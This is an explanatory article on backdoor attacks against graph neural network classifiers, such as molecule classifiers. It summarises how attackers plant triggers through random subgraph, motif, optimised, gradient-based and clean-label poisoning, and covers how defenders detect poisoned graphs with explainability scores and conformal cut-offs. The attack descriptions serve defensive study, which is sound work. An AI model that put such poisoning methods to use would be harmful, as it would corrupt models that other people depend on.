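# Detecting backdoored graphs with a cut-off set on a small clean validation set

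## Graph classifiers, backdoors and the defender's three goals

A graph classifier is a machine-learning model that takes in a whole graph, meaning a network such as a molecule or the payments around a Bitcoin transaction, and gives it a single label. A backdoor is a hidden rule, planted by an attacker, that makes the model give the attacker's chosen label to any graph containing a certain pattern, called the trigger. The model treats all other graphs normally. Research on these attacks began in 2020, when two groups each published what they called the first one. Jiang and Li (2022) published the first method for detecting them in *Defending Against Backdoor Attack on Graph Nerual Network by Explainability*. Their method scores every graph for signs of a trigger and flags those whose score lies beyond a cut-off, which the defender learns from a small set of graphs known to be clean.

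### Graphs and graph neural networks

A graph consists of nodes, edges that join pairs of nodes, and usually some features attached to each node. In MUTAG, a standard collection of 188 chemical compounds, each compound is a graph whose nodes are atoms and whose edges are bonds. Each graph's label records whether the compound causes mutations. The graphs are small, with an average of 17.93 atoms and 19.79 bonds, according to *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training* (Downer, Wang and Wang, 2024).

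The classifiers at issue are graph neural networks, which work in two stages. The first is message passing. Every node starts with a vector of numbers, its features, and in each round the network replaces that vector with a combination of the node's own vector and those of its neighbours. Xu, Xue and Picek (2021), in *Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*, write one round as

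Zₖ = AGGREGATE(A, Zₖ₋₁; θₖ)

where Zₖ holds the vectors of all nodes after round k, A is the adjacency matrix (a table of which nodes share an edge) and θₖ stands for the weights that training adjusts. In a graph convolutional network, or GCN, the aggregation is a weighted sum over the node and its neighbours, multiplied by a learned matrix and passed through a simple non-linear function. After k rounds a node's vector reflects everything within k edges of it. With three rounds, the vector of a carbon atom carries traces of atoms three bonds away.

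The second stage, the readout, pools the node vectors into one vector for the whole graph, sometimes by adding them. A small ordinary neural network then turns the pooled vector into a probability for each label. Because the readout uses every node, a few altered atoms anywhere in a molecule can shift the vector used for the prediction.

### How an attacker plants a backdoor

*Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2020) describes the simplest attack. The attacker generates a small random subgraph as the trigger and picks some of the training graphs. In each of these, the attacker randomly selects as many nodes as the trigger has, replaces the edges among them with the trigger's edges, and changes the graph's label to the target label. The defender, unaware of the changes, trains a model on the altered and unaltered graphs together. The altered graphs share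 the trigger and the label but often little else, so the model learns to associate the two. Later, the attacker inserts the trigger into any graph they want the model to give the target label.

In that paper's default settings, the trigger has a fifth as many nodes as the average graph, each pair of its nodes has an 80% chance of sharing an edge, and the attacker poisons 5% of the training graphs. On MUTAG, this means a trigger of four atoms with about five bonds among the six possible pairs, and about six altered molecules if two thirds of the compounds are used for training. With these settings, Jiang and Li found that the classifier assigned the target label to 77% of the trigger-carrying graphs in their MUTAG test.

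Such a trigger is conspicuous by design. In an average MUTAG compound, only about 13% of atom pairs share a bond, whereas 80% of the trigger's node pairs are connected. Zhang and colleagues wanted a pattern that clean graphs would hardly ever contain, so that the model could associate it with the target label without interference. When they made the graphs of a Twitter data set sparser, the attack's success dipped at the point where the graphs were exactly as dense as the trigger. Making the trigger blend in therefore makes the attack less reliable, and much of the detection literature depends on this trade-off.

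But the trigger can differ from graph to graph, so a defender can't rely on looking for one fixed shape. When Zhang and colleagues used a new random trigger for every graph, keeping only its size and density the same, the attack worked nearly as well (81% on Twitter, against 82% with a fixed trigger).

Later attacks vary the shape of the trigger, its position or the labels, and six types recur in tests of detectors:

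- **Random subgraph.** This is the attack just described, with a random trigger at random nodes and changed labels.
- **Low-importance nodes.** Xu, Xue and Picek keep the random trigger but place it on the nodes that matter least to the model's original prediction, as rated by an explainer (a method that estimates how much each node or edge contributed).
- **Motif.** Zheng, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Motif-Backdoor*, use patterns of three or four nodes of the kind that recur in real networks, and report that those rare in the data at hand work best.
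- **Optimised (GTA).** Xi, Pang and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Backdoor*, train a generator that designs a separate trigger for each graph, node features included.
- **Gradient-based (TRAP).** Yang, De Vel and colleagues (2022), in *Transferable Graph Backdoor Attack*, use the gradients of a stand-in model to choose which edges to change in each graph, so the trigger has no fixed pattern at all.
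- **Clean-label.** Xu and Picek (2022), in *Clean-label Backdoor Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, insert the trigger only into graphs that already have the target label, and so never need to falsify a label.

*A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* (Sun and Dai, 2025) uses a naturally occurring type of node, such as a particular kind of atom, as the trigger instead of an artificial subgraph. The attack replaces randomly chosen nodes with this type and leaves the edges unchanged. Sun and Dai report success rates near 99% with fewer than 3% of the training graphs poisoned. *BadImplant* (2026) describes an attack that plants several triggers in one model, each with its own target label, whereas most work on detection assumes one trigger and one target.

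### Why nobody can check the molecules by eye

With images, a patient person can find many poisoned examples by eye, such as a handwritten seven labelled "two". Jiang and Li point out that this check does not work for graphs, because a person usually cannot tell the true label by looking at the nodes, edges and features. For example, chemists establish by experiment whether a compound causes mutations, so a false label on a poisoned molecule looks as plausible as a true one.

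A chemist might still find the structure suspicious, since four atoms with nearly every pair bonded would be unusual. Zhang and colleagues used a machine search for suspiciously dense patches, but according to Downer and colleagues it never found more than 13% of the triggers. Attackers can also choose sparse triggers or patterns that occur in nature.

Xu and Picek suggest a more promising check on the labels. A defender could use an explainer to collect the substructures that typically justify each label, then look for graphs that lack the substructures expected for their label. A non-mutagenic compound relabelled as mutagenic might stand out. Xu and Picek raise the idea mainly to explain why an attacker would want a clean-label attack, in which every label is true and the check would therefore find no mislabelled graphs. Still, the check focuses on what the model relies on to classify a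 graph rather than on how the graph looks. Jiang and Li's explainability score also focuses on what the model relies on, by measuring how far one small part of a graph decides the prediction.

### The threat model and the three goals

In Jiang and Li's threat model, the attacker can insert triggers into a small fraction of the training graphs, change the labels of those graphs, and insert triggers into graphs that the finished model will classify. This fits a situation in which many outsiders contribute data and some of them are dishonest. The threat model does not give the attacker any control over the model's architecture, the training procedure or the defender's own clean graphs.

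Not every backdoor attack poisons the victim's training data. In Xi and colleagues' work, the attacker tampers with a pre-trained model and offers it for reuse. A victim may adapt that model to a new task using clean training data, in which case searching the data for triggers would find nothing.

Jiang and Li set the defender three goals:

1. identify as many of the trigger-carrying graphs as possible;
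2. leave the model's accuracy on clean graphs intact;
3. disable the backdoor, for instance by removing the malicious graphs or repairing the network.

The goals conflict. A stricter detector catches more triggers but also flags more clean graphs, and whatever the defender then does to the flagged graphs may spoil correct predictions. Achieving the first goal also does not guarantee the third. Finding most of the poisoned training graphs does not remove the backdoor from the model, and the few that remain may be enough to reintroduce it when the model is retrained.

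The defender pursues these goals with a clean validation set, a small collection of graphs known to be free of triggers. Jiang and Li assume that the defender has one, and Downer and colleagues use 50 graphs by default. That is a small share of AIDS, another benchmark, which has 2,000 compounds, but more than a quarter of MUTAG. The assumption is also somewhat awkward, because if nobody can recognise a poisoned molecule by looking at it, the defender can't confirm by inspection that a graph is clean and has to trust its source.

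The defender does not know the trigger's shape, size or position. The attacker's knowledge of the defence is a separate assumption. Downer and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the detection method, and they design an attack that exploits this knowledge.

### Screening before training and screening at test time

The two main detectors look for triggers at different stages. Jiang and Li run theirs alongside the trained model to score each graph as it arrives, while Downer and colleagues use theirs to search the training set. Both detectors need a trained model, which may well be backdoored, because they compute their scores from how that model reaches its predictions.

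A defender who screens training graphs has access to all of them, has time to examine them, and can remove suspicious ones and retrain the model. Removing clean graphs by mistake loses some training data. Missing backdoored graphs is more serious, because the model still learns the attacker's rule from them.

At test time the model already carries the backdoor, and the defender screens graphs one at a time. Someone is usually waiting for an answer, so after flagging a graph the system must also refuse it, pass it to a person, or clean it and classify it again. A missed graph is one successful attack but does no further damage to the model. Screening at this stage can also help against a tampered pre-trained model, where the training data contain no evidence of the backdoor. A good result at training time is weak evidence of a good result at test time, and vice versa, partly because an experimenter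 fixes the share of poisoned training graphs in advance, while the share of future graphs that carry the trigger is unknown.

### Measuring a detector and measuring an attack

Suppose a defender screens 150 training molecules, of which 30 carry a trigger. That is a poison rate (the share of training graphs that carry the trigger) of 20%, the figure Downer and colleagues use. An imaginary detector gives these results:

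| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries the trigger | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Clean | 12 | 108 | 120 |
| Total | 36 | 114 | 150 |

The detection rate, or recall, is the share of trigger-carrying graphs that the detector flags, here 24 of 30, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of clean graphs that it flags, here 12 of 120, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged graphs that carry a trigger, here 24 of 36, or 67%. It falls as triggers become rarer, even if the other two rates stay the same.

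The terms in the papers are easy to confuse. Jiang and Li call the false alarm rate the "false rejection rate". They use FAR for the false acceptance rate, the share of trigger-carrying graphs that go undetected, which would be 20% in the table.

F1 combines precision and the detection rate in one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

In the example, F1 is 0.73. Downer and colleagues prefer F1 to plain accuracy, the share of all graphs that the detector sorts correctly, because most graphs are clean and accuracy can be high even when the detector misses backdoored ones. The imaginary detector has an accuracy of 88%, but one that never flagged anything would still reach 80%, with an F1 of zero. F1 also has a baseline above zero, since a detector that flagged all 150 molecules would score 0.33.

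Unlike all these figures, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not depend on the choice of cut-off. The curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the cut-off moves through its whole range. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen trigger-carrying graph has a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 means guesswork and 1 means perfect separation. A high AUC is evidence that a good cut-off exists, but not that a defender with a few dozen clean graphs will find it.

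Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test graphs that the classifier labels correctly, with or without a defence. Zhang and colleagues call it "backdoor accuracy" when the classifier has a backdoor, and Jiang and Li call it "defense accuracy" when a defence is in place, but the calculation is the same. In the Twitter experiment, the attack lowered clean accuracy only from 71% to 69%, too little for a defender to notice.

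The attack success rate is the share of trigger-carrying test graphs that receive the target label. Experimenters normally count only graphs whose true label is a different one, since the others would prove nothing. Even then the rate does not start from zero, because an ordinary model makes mistakes. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a clean model gave the target label to clean graphs of other classes:

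| Data set | Clean model, no trigger | Backdoored model, with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 40% | 78% |
| Twitter | 19% | 82% |
| COLLAB | 25% | 75% |

On the Bitcoin data, the backdoor accounts for roughly half of the reported attack success rate, and a defence that reduced the rate to the 40% baseline would have undone the attack's whole effect. Xu and Picek report that their clean-label attack on MUTAG succeeds in 88% of cases with one type of network and 85% with another, but they give no such baseline. They also test on only a fifth of the collection, about 38 molecules, and fewer once those with the target label are excluded. One molecule changes the rate in a single run by more than 2.5 percentage points, so small differences between attacks or defences on MUTAG deserve little weight.

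## Scoring a graph by how much one small part decides the prediction

Triggers vary in shape, size and position, but every successful one must move the prediction to the target label even though the graph's other atoms or transactions support a different label. Jiang and Li therefore test whether one small part of a graph decides the prediction. If it does, deleting that part should change the prediction sharply, and deleting everything else should barely change it. They expect a clean graph to behave differently because many of its parts contribute to its label.

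To compute the score, an explainer first rates every edge and marks those that pass a threshold. The classifier then runs twice more, once on the graph without the marked edges and once on the marked edges alone.

### Rating the edges

Jiang and Li use an explainer called integrated gradients, which they run through Captum, a software library for explaining models. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced the method for neural networks in general. It compares the actual input x with a neutral baseline x′ and gives the i-th input the rating

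ratingᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the model's output. A tutorial, *Explaining GNN Model Predictions using Captum*, adapts this to graphs by attaching a weight to each edge. The weight multiplies the message that passes along the edge, so a weight of 1 leaves the edge as it is and a weight of 0 removes it. The real graph has all weights at 1 and the baseline has all weights at 0, which simplifies the formula for an edge e to

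ratingₑ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂wₑ dα, with every edge weight set to α

In practice, the program raises the weights of all the edges together from 0 to 1 in small steps. At each step it records how sensitive the output is to the weight of edge e, and the edge's rating is the average of these sensitivities. Sundararajan and colleagues say this takes 20 to 300 runs of the network.

A simpler method would measure the response only on the complete graph. Sundararajan and colleagues show why this can fail. A function may rise from 0 to 1 and then go flat, so its slope at the actual input is zero even though the input caused the whole rise. This is likely to happen with a backdoored prediction, because once the trigger has pushed the probability to 0.97, a slight change to any single edge barely moves it.

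The ratings from integrated gradients also add up to the difference between the output on the real input and the output on the baseline, a property called completeness. If a molecule gets the target label with probability 0.97, and the same atoms without any bonds get it with probability 0.30, the bond ratings add up to 0.67. Edges that count against the predicted label get negative ratings. The tutorial discards the minus signs and then divides every rating by the largest, so they all fall between 0 and 1. Jiang and Li mention normalising the ratings but don't specify how they treat the signs. If they discard the signs, an edge that counts against the predicted label can end up among the marked edges.

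### From ratings to a score

Suppose a threshold has already divided the edges of a graph G into a marked set m and the rest. Let P stand for the probability of the label that the model predicts for the whole graph. Jiang and Li then define

Fidelity = P(G) − P(G without m)

Infidelity = P(G) − P(m alone)

Explainability score = Fidelity − Infidelity

Their formulas average over N graphs, as researchers do when they compare explainers, but a detector scores one graph at a time, so N is 1. Two imaginary graphs show the calculation:

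| | Trigger-carrying graph | Clean graph |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the whole graph | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Probability without the marked edges | 0.12 | 0.68 |
| Probability for the marked edges alone | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Fidelity | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| Infidelity | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Explainability score | 0.83 | 0.03 |

*A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes fidelity as a measure of whether the marked part is necessary for the prediction, and infidelity as a measure of whether it is sufficient. Fidelity alone would not be enough for a detector, because a clean graph can also have high fidelity. For example, if the prediction for a clean graph depends on two halves together, its probability might fall from 0.90 to 0.30 without the marked half and to 0.35 without the other. The fidelity is then 0.60, which looks suspicious, but the infidelity is 0.55, so the score (fidelity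 minus infidelity) is only 0.05.

The probability for the whole graph appears in both definitions and cancels out:

Explainability score = P(m alone) − P(G without m)

In the example, the score is 0.95 − 0.12 = 0.83 for the graph with the trigger and 0.71 − 0.68 = 0.03 for the clean one. The score lies between −1 and 1 and does not depend directly on the model's confidence in its original prediction.

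In their version of the score, Downer and colleagues measure each change as the absolute change in distance between the model's output and the graph's label. With two labels, this usually multiplies the score by about 1.41. The versions diverge when the marked edges alone give a higher probability than the whole graph, say 0.99 instead of 0.90. Infidelity is then −0.09 by Jiang and Li's formula, which raises the score, whereas the same change lowers the score in Downer and colleagues' version.

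A graph is suspicious if it scores higher than every graph in the clean validation set. Jiang and Li report that graphs with a trigger score far higher than clean ones on all three of their data sets (AIDS, Bitcoin and MUTAG). However, Guan, Du and Liu (2023), in *XGBD*, found that the score separated the two much less clearly when they retested it with another explainer.

### Adapting the mask to an unknown trigger size

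The score depends heavily on how many edges the threshold marks. As *Zorro* (2021) points out, marking the complete input already gives the maximum fidelity. It also gives an infidelity of zero, so a defender who marked every edge would get high scores for clean and trigger-carrying graphs alike. For this reason, *FlowX* (2022) compares explainers only at similar levels of sparsity, the share of edges left unmarked:

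Sparsity = 1 − (number of marked edges / number of edges)

Jiang and Li don't hold sparsity constant, because no single value suits every trigger. In a graph with 100 edges, a defender who always marks 10 leaves at least 70 edges of an 80-edge trigger, which may still work. Always marking 80 would remove a 10-edge trigger, but also 70 edges that aren't part of it.

Their solution is to infer the trigger's size from how unevenly the explainer rates the edges. They compare the ratings to money. If 10 people out of 100 share 100 dollars, the gap between rich and poor is wide, and if 80 people share it, the gap is narrower. Completeness makes the comparison apt, since the ratings must add up to a fixed total. Jiang and Li measure the unevenness with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the ratings divided by their mean:

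c = σ / μ

They then use c, kept between 0 and 1, as the sparsity, so a graph with c = 0.7 has 30% of its edges marked. The more spread out the ratings are, the smaller the marked set, which suits a small trigger.

Suppose that the trigger's k edges share the whole total equally and the other 100 − k edges get zero. The coefficient c is then √((100 − k)/k), which is 3 for a trigger of 10 edges and 0.5 for one of 80. It rises as the trigger shrinks, as the sparsity should, but its values are wrong. At 0.5, the defender marks 50 edges, so at least 30 of the 80 trigger edges go unmarked. A sparsity of 3 is impossible, and reducing it to 1 would leave no edges marked. Capping it at 0.9 would mark exactly the right 10 edges here, but would also mark only 10 edges of a 40-edge trigger. In this idealised case, the formula c²/(1 + c²) would give the correct sparsity for every trigger size. Jiang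 and Li don't state how they keep c within its range.

Real ratings are messier, and no formula based on c alone can always recover the trigger's size. If each of 10 trigger edges is rated three times as high as each of the other 90 edges, c is 0.5, the same as for the 80-edge trigger with all other edges rated zero. The defender would mark 50 edges in both graphs. That is too many for the small trigger, but the score may still be high because the marked set contains the whole trigger. For the large trigger, the 30 unmarked trigger edges may be enough to preserve the prediction, which would lower the fidelity.

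Clean graphs are a more serious problem. Jiang and Li expect the edges of a clean graph to have similar ratings, since no part stands out, but similar ratings give a low c, so the defender marks many edges. If the ratings range evenly from 0.8 to 1, c is about 0.06 and the defender marks 94% of the edges. In a ring of identical atoms with identical bonds, every bond has the same rating, so c is zero and the defender marks the whole ring. The defender then compares the intact ring with a set of separate atoms, and the score may be high because every bond matters equally.

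*GStarX* (2022) corrects for the size of the marked set by multiplying fidelity by the share of edges left unmarked, and infidelity by the share marked. This would stop large marked sets from inflating the scores of clean graphs, but it would also make large triggers harder to detect. With 80 of 100 edges marked, a fidelity of 0.85 falls to 0.17.

Jiang and Li's evidence for the adaptive mask is a set of plots of the ratings for two trigger sizes, 20% and 60% of the average number of nodes. As Jiang and Li predicted, the ratings are closer together for the larger trigger. They also say the adaptive mask works much better than a fixed threshold across different triggers, but they report no experiment comparing the two.

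### Whether clean predictions rest on many parts

Everything so far assumes that the evidence for a prediction is concentrated in graphs that carry a trigger and dispersed in clean ones. Jiang and Li illustrate dispersed evidence with pictures of cats and dogs, which people tell apart by several features, so covering a cat's ears rarely causes a mistake. Guan and colleagues make the same assumption. They report that the part of a poisoned graph that an explainer picks out gets almost the same prediction score as the whole graph, while in clean graphs the features outside that part also make a real contribution. In their drawings of MUTAG compounds with triggers of three and four nodes, the parts the explainer marks closely match the triggers. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *E-SAGE*, also find that trigger edges and clean edges have markedly different importance scores, and their defence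 removes edges on that basis.

A small part of a clean graph can also decide its prediction, as an example from chemistry shows. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) uses a dataset of 4,337 molecules, much larger than MUTAG. In this dataset, a benzene ring with a nitro group attached is a strong sign that a molecule causes mutations. For one experiment, the researchers kept only the 448 mutagens that have this group and the 1,853 non-mutagens that lack it. They trained a three-layer graph convolutional network, which reached 98% accuracy, and then searched each molecule for a small set of edges that was necessary and sufficient for the prediction.

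The sets they found had about 15 edges on average. Deleting those edges changed 97% of the predictions, and keeping only those edges preserved 100%. No attacker had altered the data, yet the molecules behaved as Jiang and Li expect graphs with triggers to behave. With two labels, any molecule that passes both tests has an explainability score above zero, and the score is close to 1 if the model's predictions on the two parts are confident. A detector of this kind can therefore mistake a nitro group on a benzene ring for a trigger.

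How often this happens depends on the data. The experiment used molecules selected so that one group would decide the class. In the full collection, 1,953 of the 2,401 mutagens don't have that group. The marked sets were also not very small, since the selected molecules average about 33 edges. Another explainer changed 96% of the predictions by deleting fewer than eight edges, but keeping only those edges preserved just 7%. The researchers did not filter NCI1, a collection of compounds tested against lung cancer, in this way. Deleting about 18 edges there changed every prediction, and keeping only those edges preserved 64%. The evidence was more spread out in NCI1, although the model was much less accurate (69%).

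The result also does not carry over directly to MUTAG. Guan and colleagues describe its compounds as nitroaromatic, so a nitro group on an aromatic ring probably doesn't separate its two classes. A good result on MUTAG is therefore weak evidence about molecules whose class does depend on one group. If the clean validation set includes such molecules, they can raise the cut-off so far that graphs with triggers score below it. If the set doesn't include them, the detector will wrongly flag them when they appear later.

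The argument that triggers override other evidence also has an exception in clean-label attacks, where the trigger and the natural evidence in the poisoned training graphs point to the same label. Deleting the trigger may leave enough natural evidence to preserve the prediction, which would make fidelity low. However, when Downer and colleagues retested the score on its own, its average F1 was only slightly lower for clean-label attacks than for ordinary random ones (0.51 against 0.54).

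Both parts of a divided graph may also look unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that an image model's output may fall after part of the input is changed simply because the result is unfamiliar. *GInX-Eval* (2023) shows the effect on MUTAG, where a network's internal representations of the marked parts of a toxic molecule lie closer to those of non-toxic molecules. This matters more for the explainability score than for fidelity or infidelity alone, because the prediction for the intact graph cancels out and the score depends only on the predictions for the two parts. Suppose the model assigns the target label to almost any fragment of a molecule with a probability of about 0.9. A graph carrying the trigger would then score near zero, even if the trigger fully decided the original prediction.

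### Sparse graphs and triggers that edges can't reveal

Jiang and Li found that the vast majority of the trigger-carrying graphs their detector missed were sparse, with few edges. Their explanation is that every edge of a sparse graph matters to the prediction, so deleting a few does a lot of damage whether or not they belong to a trigger. In the extreme case, the trigger may make up the whole graph.

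The average MUTAG compound, for example, has 18 atoms and 20 bonds. If a defender deletes five bonds, the remaining 15 can't connect all 18 atoms, and the molecule breaks into at least three pieces. This also happens to clean compounds, so their fidelity may be high too, which narrows the gap between clean and trigger-carrying graphs. By contrast, the average graph in IMDB-BINARY, a data set about actors who appear in the same films, has roughly 20 nodes and 97 edges, so it can lose five edges and remain almost the same.

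But Jiang and Li describe only the missed graphs. Molecules are sparse in general, so sparse graphs might dominate the misses simply because they dominate the data. Establishing that the detector misses them more often would require the share of sparse graphs among those it caught as well. The retest by Downer and colleagues provides a rough check, since it covers data sets of very different density. These are the average F1 scores for the explainability score alone against random triggers:

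| Data set | Edges per node | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIDS (molecules) | 1.0 | 0.58 |
| MUTAG (molecules) | 1.1 | 0.42 |
| PROTEINS (protein structures) | 1.9 | 0.54 |
| DBLP (citations) | 1.9 | 0.71 |
| IMDB-BINARY (actors, two genres) | 4.9 | 0.44 |
| IMDB-MULTI (actors, three genres) | 5.1 | 0.81 |

Flagging every graph would score 0.33, so the result for MUTAG is poor. The result for IMDB-BINARY is hardly better, even though its graphs are much denser, so density alone can't explain where the score fails. The comparison also doesn't directly test Jiang and Li's results, because Downer and colleagues used a different explainer, GNNExplainer, which learns a weight for each edge by trial and adjustment.

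The score can be no better than the set the explainer marks. Downer and colleagues inspected the parts marked by three explainers, including Captum's, and found all three explainers inconsistent. GNNExplainer marked all six trigger edges in one MUTAG graph, but mixed trigger and clean features in a PROTEINS graph. In a DBLP graph, it found the trigger's nodes but missed most of its edges. When Downer and colleagues retested the score against motif triggers, its average F1 was only 0.29. They say this attack is hard to detect because its triggers are small, and these triggers also have less influence on the prediction.

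Some triggers contain little for an edge-based explainer to mark. Downer and colleagues included triggers in which each pair of nodes had only a 1% chance of sharing an edge. The attacker replaces the existing edges among the chosen nodes, so such a trigger consists mostly of missing edges, but the explainer rates only the edges that are present. The trigger in Sun and Dai's attack is also hard for such an explainer to mark, because it is a type of node. Deleting edges leaves those nodes in the graph, and the readout still includes them in the vector used for the prediction.

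### Small models learn the trigger late

The score can reveal a trigger only after the model has learned to rely on it, and Jiang and Li observed that this takes longer in a small model. During training, a model with 4,611 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) still had a low attack success rate when its clean accuracy peaked. In a model with 27,973 parameters, both measures rose quickly and peaked at almost the same time. Jiang and Li also found that a larger trigger made the attack succeed sooner.

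Many developers already use early stopping, ending training when accuracy stops improving. Jiang and Li note that stopping the smaller model after 50 passes through the data would have made the attack almost completely ineffective. They suggest a future defence could choose a model just powerful enough to learn the clean graphs but not the trigger.

Research on other kinds of model supports the general link between capacity and backdoors:

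- *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) identifies the model's complexity as one of three factors in an attack's success, along with the trigger's size and the share of poisoned examples. Strong regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model simple during training, can prevent it from learning the backdoor.
- *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) reports experiments in which a model with 1 million parameters never acquired the backdoor, one with 5 million sometimes did, and the attack grew stronger and more consistent at 30 million.
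- *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) compares a model that learns its own features with a simpler linear one. On a synthetic data set with 1% of the examples poisoned and the strongest trigger, the attack success rate was 70% for the model that learns features and 33% for the linear one, while clean accuracy was 93% for both.

These results don't establish a safe number of parameters. Jiang and Li's larger model is tiny compared with the million-parameter model that resisted its attack, so safety probably depends on a model's capacity relative to the task and the trigger.

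Reducing a model's capacity can also make it less accurate. Xi and colleagues tested their optimised attack on graph networks with one, two and three layers. Going from one layer to three raised the attack success rate by about 3.7% and overall accuracy by 3%, and they concluded that simplifying the network might not be a practical defence. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) reports the same trade-off in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model. *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space* (2024) reports that limiting a language model's capacity requires careful tuning for each attack and is still less effective against complex triggers, such as a particular sentence structure.

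Jiang and Li's proposal differs in that it depends on when the model learns the trigger, not only on how well it has learned it by the end. However, they compared only two models, and an attacker could respond with a larger trigger. Screening training data with a small model is also risky. If the small model hasn't learned the trigger, it will give poisoned graphs ordinary scores, and the defender may then backdoor a larger model by training it on the same graphs.

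## Setting the cut-off from a few clean graphs

A defender can't interpret an explainability score of 0.4 without knowing how high clean graphs score. Jiang and Li run the suspect model on every graph in the clean validation set and use the highest score as the cut-off. They treat any later graph that scores higher as malicious.

They describe the validation set only as a "small collection", without giving its size. They also claim low false acceptance and false rejection rates but include no table of either. Their accuracy results give a rough lower limit on the share of clean graphs flagged. In one experiment on the AIDS dataset, clean accuracy was 4 percentage points lower with the defence than without it. The defence alters only the graphs it flags, so if both figures come from the same model, it must have flagged at least 4% of the clean graphs.

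Their prose and pseudocode also differ on ties. In the prose, a graph is flagged only if it scores above the cut-off, while in the pseudocode a score equal to the cut-off is enough. This matters if the data contain duplicates, because a clean molecule identical to the highest-scoring validation molecule gets the same score, and the pseudocode flags it. The prose version is safer, since ties can then only reduce the number of false alarms.

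### What the rule guarantees

Suppose the defender has n clean validation graphs and a new clean graph arrives. Assume that the n + 1 graphs are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is as likely as any other. This holds if they all come independently from the same source. Each graph is then equally likely to have the highest score, and the new one triggers a false alarm only if it comes first:

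Expected false alarm rate = 1/(n + 1)

The result doesn't depend on the type of network, the explainer or the shape of the score's distribution. But it holds only on average over possible validation sets, and a defender has just one. If the graphs in that set happen to score low, the cut-off will be too low for every later graph.

To see how bad this can get, take the score that exactly a share x of all clean graphs exceed. The realised false alarm rate is above x only if all n validation graphs fall below that score. For independent graphs,

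P(realised rate > x) = (1 − x)ⁿ

Setting this probability to 5% gives a limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), and the realised rate stays below that limit with 95% confidence.

| Clean validation graphs | Expected false alarm rate | 95% limit on the realised rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.8% | 13.9% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| 99 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 299 | 0.3% | 1.0% |

The realised rate exceeds the expected one about 37% of the time. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe the average as a guarantee across a population of researchers, each with their own data, that may not hold for a particular researcher. Because the rate varies this much, we can infer little about the size of Jiang and Li's validation set from the 4% rate on AIDS. A set of 24 graphs gives 4% on average, but a set of 50 would still give 4% or more in 13% of cases.

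*Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) points out that chance also affects the measured false alarm rate. If a detector's true rate is 2% and an experimenter tests it on 38 clean molecules, nearly half of such tests will show no false alarms.

### Lower cut-offs and conformal p-values

More generally, the defender can use the k-th highest validation score as the cut-off, with k = 1 giving Jiang and Li's rule. A new clean graph exceeds this score only if it ranks among the top k of all n + 1 graphs, so the expected false alarm rate is k/(n + 1). According to Bates and colleagues, the realised rate follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k.

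A conformal p-value expresses the same ranking for each graph:

p = (1 + number of validation graphs that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

If three of 50 clean graphs score at least as high as the new graph, its p-value is 4/51, or 7.8%. The defender chooses a target false alarm rate and flags every graph whose p-value is at or below it. The defender then flags a clean graph with probability at most the target, on average over validation sets.

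A larger validation set makes the realised false-positive rate more predictable, even if the target stays the same. With 19 graphs and the highest score as the cut-off, the expected rate is 5% and the 95% upper limit is 14.6%. With 99 graphs and the fifth-highest score, the expected rate is still 5%, but the upper limit falls to 9.0%. Using the fifth-highest score also prevents one unusual clean graph from setting the cut-off.

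Downer and colleagues go much further. To avoid outliers, they use the 75th percentile of the validation scores for measures that a trigger should raise, and the 25th for those it should lower. One measure alone would therefore flag about a quarter of clean graphs, although their detector can require that several measures flag the same graph.

Another way to lower the cut-off is to discard the highest calibration scores as outliers. Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) do this in *CBD*, a detector that inspects whole image classifiers instead of single inputs. The defender gets the calibration scores by training extra models with the same architecture on a small clean data set. Discarding scores weakens the formal guarantee considerably. With 50 calibration scores, ten of them discarded, and a nominal target of 5%, their theorem bounds the false alarm rate only by a beta distribution with a mean of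 25%. Their measured rates on four data sets were between 0% and 10%. They expect the calibration scores to be higher than those of properly trained clean models, which would make the bound pessimistic.

### How many clean graphs a target needs

With n clean graphs, a conformal p-value can't be lower than 1/(n + 1), so a target of 1% requires at least 99 clean graphs. With 98, the lowest possible p-value is slightly above 1%, so a detector that meets the target never flags anything. Setting aside 99 graphs takes 5% of the AIDS collection but more than half of MUTAG, leaving 89 molecules for both training and testing.

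Even with 99 clean graphs, the defender meets the target only on average. To be 95% confident that the actual rate is below 1%, the defender needs 299 clean graphs, more than MUTAG contains. For a 5% limit, 59 are enough.

Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, also aim for a limit that holds with high confidence. If α is the highest acceptable false alarm rate and δ is the acceptable risk of exceeding it, they choose the cut-off so that a share

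1 − α + √(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

of the validation scores lies at or below it. The square root is a safety margin. With δ at 5% and their default of 1,000 validation examples, it is 4.3 percentage points, so they can guarantee a rate of 5% but not one of 4%. A 1% guarantee would take more than 18,000 examples. This is far more than 299 because their margin has the same size at every level of the score, whereas the beta distribution is much tighter near the extremes.

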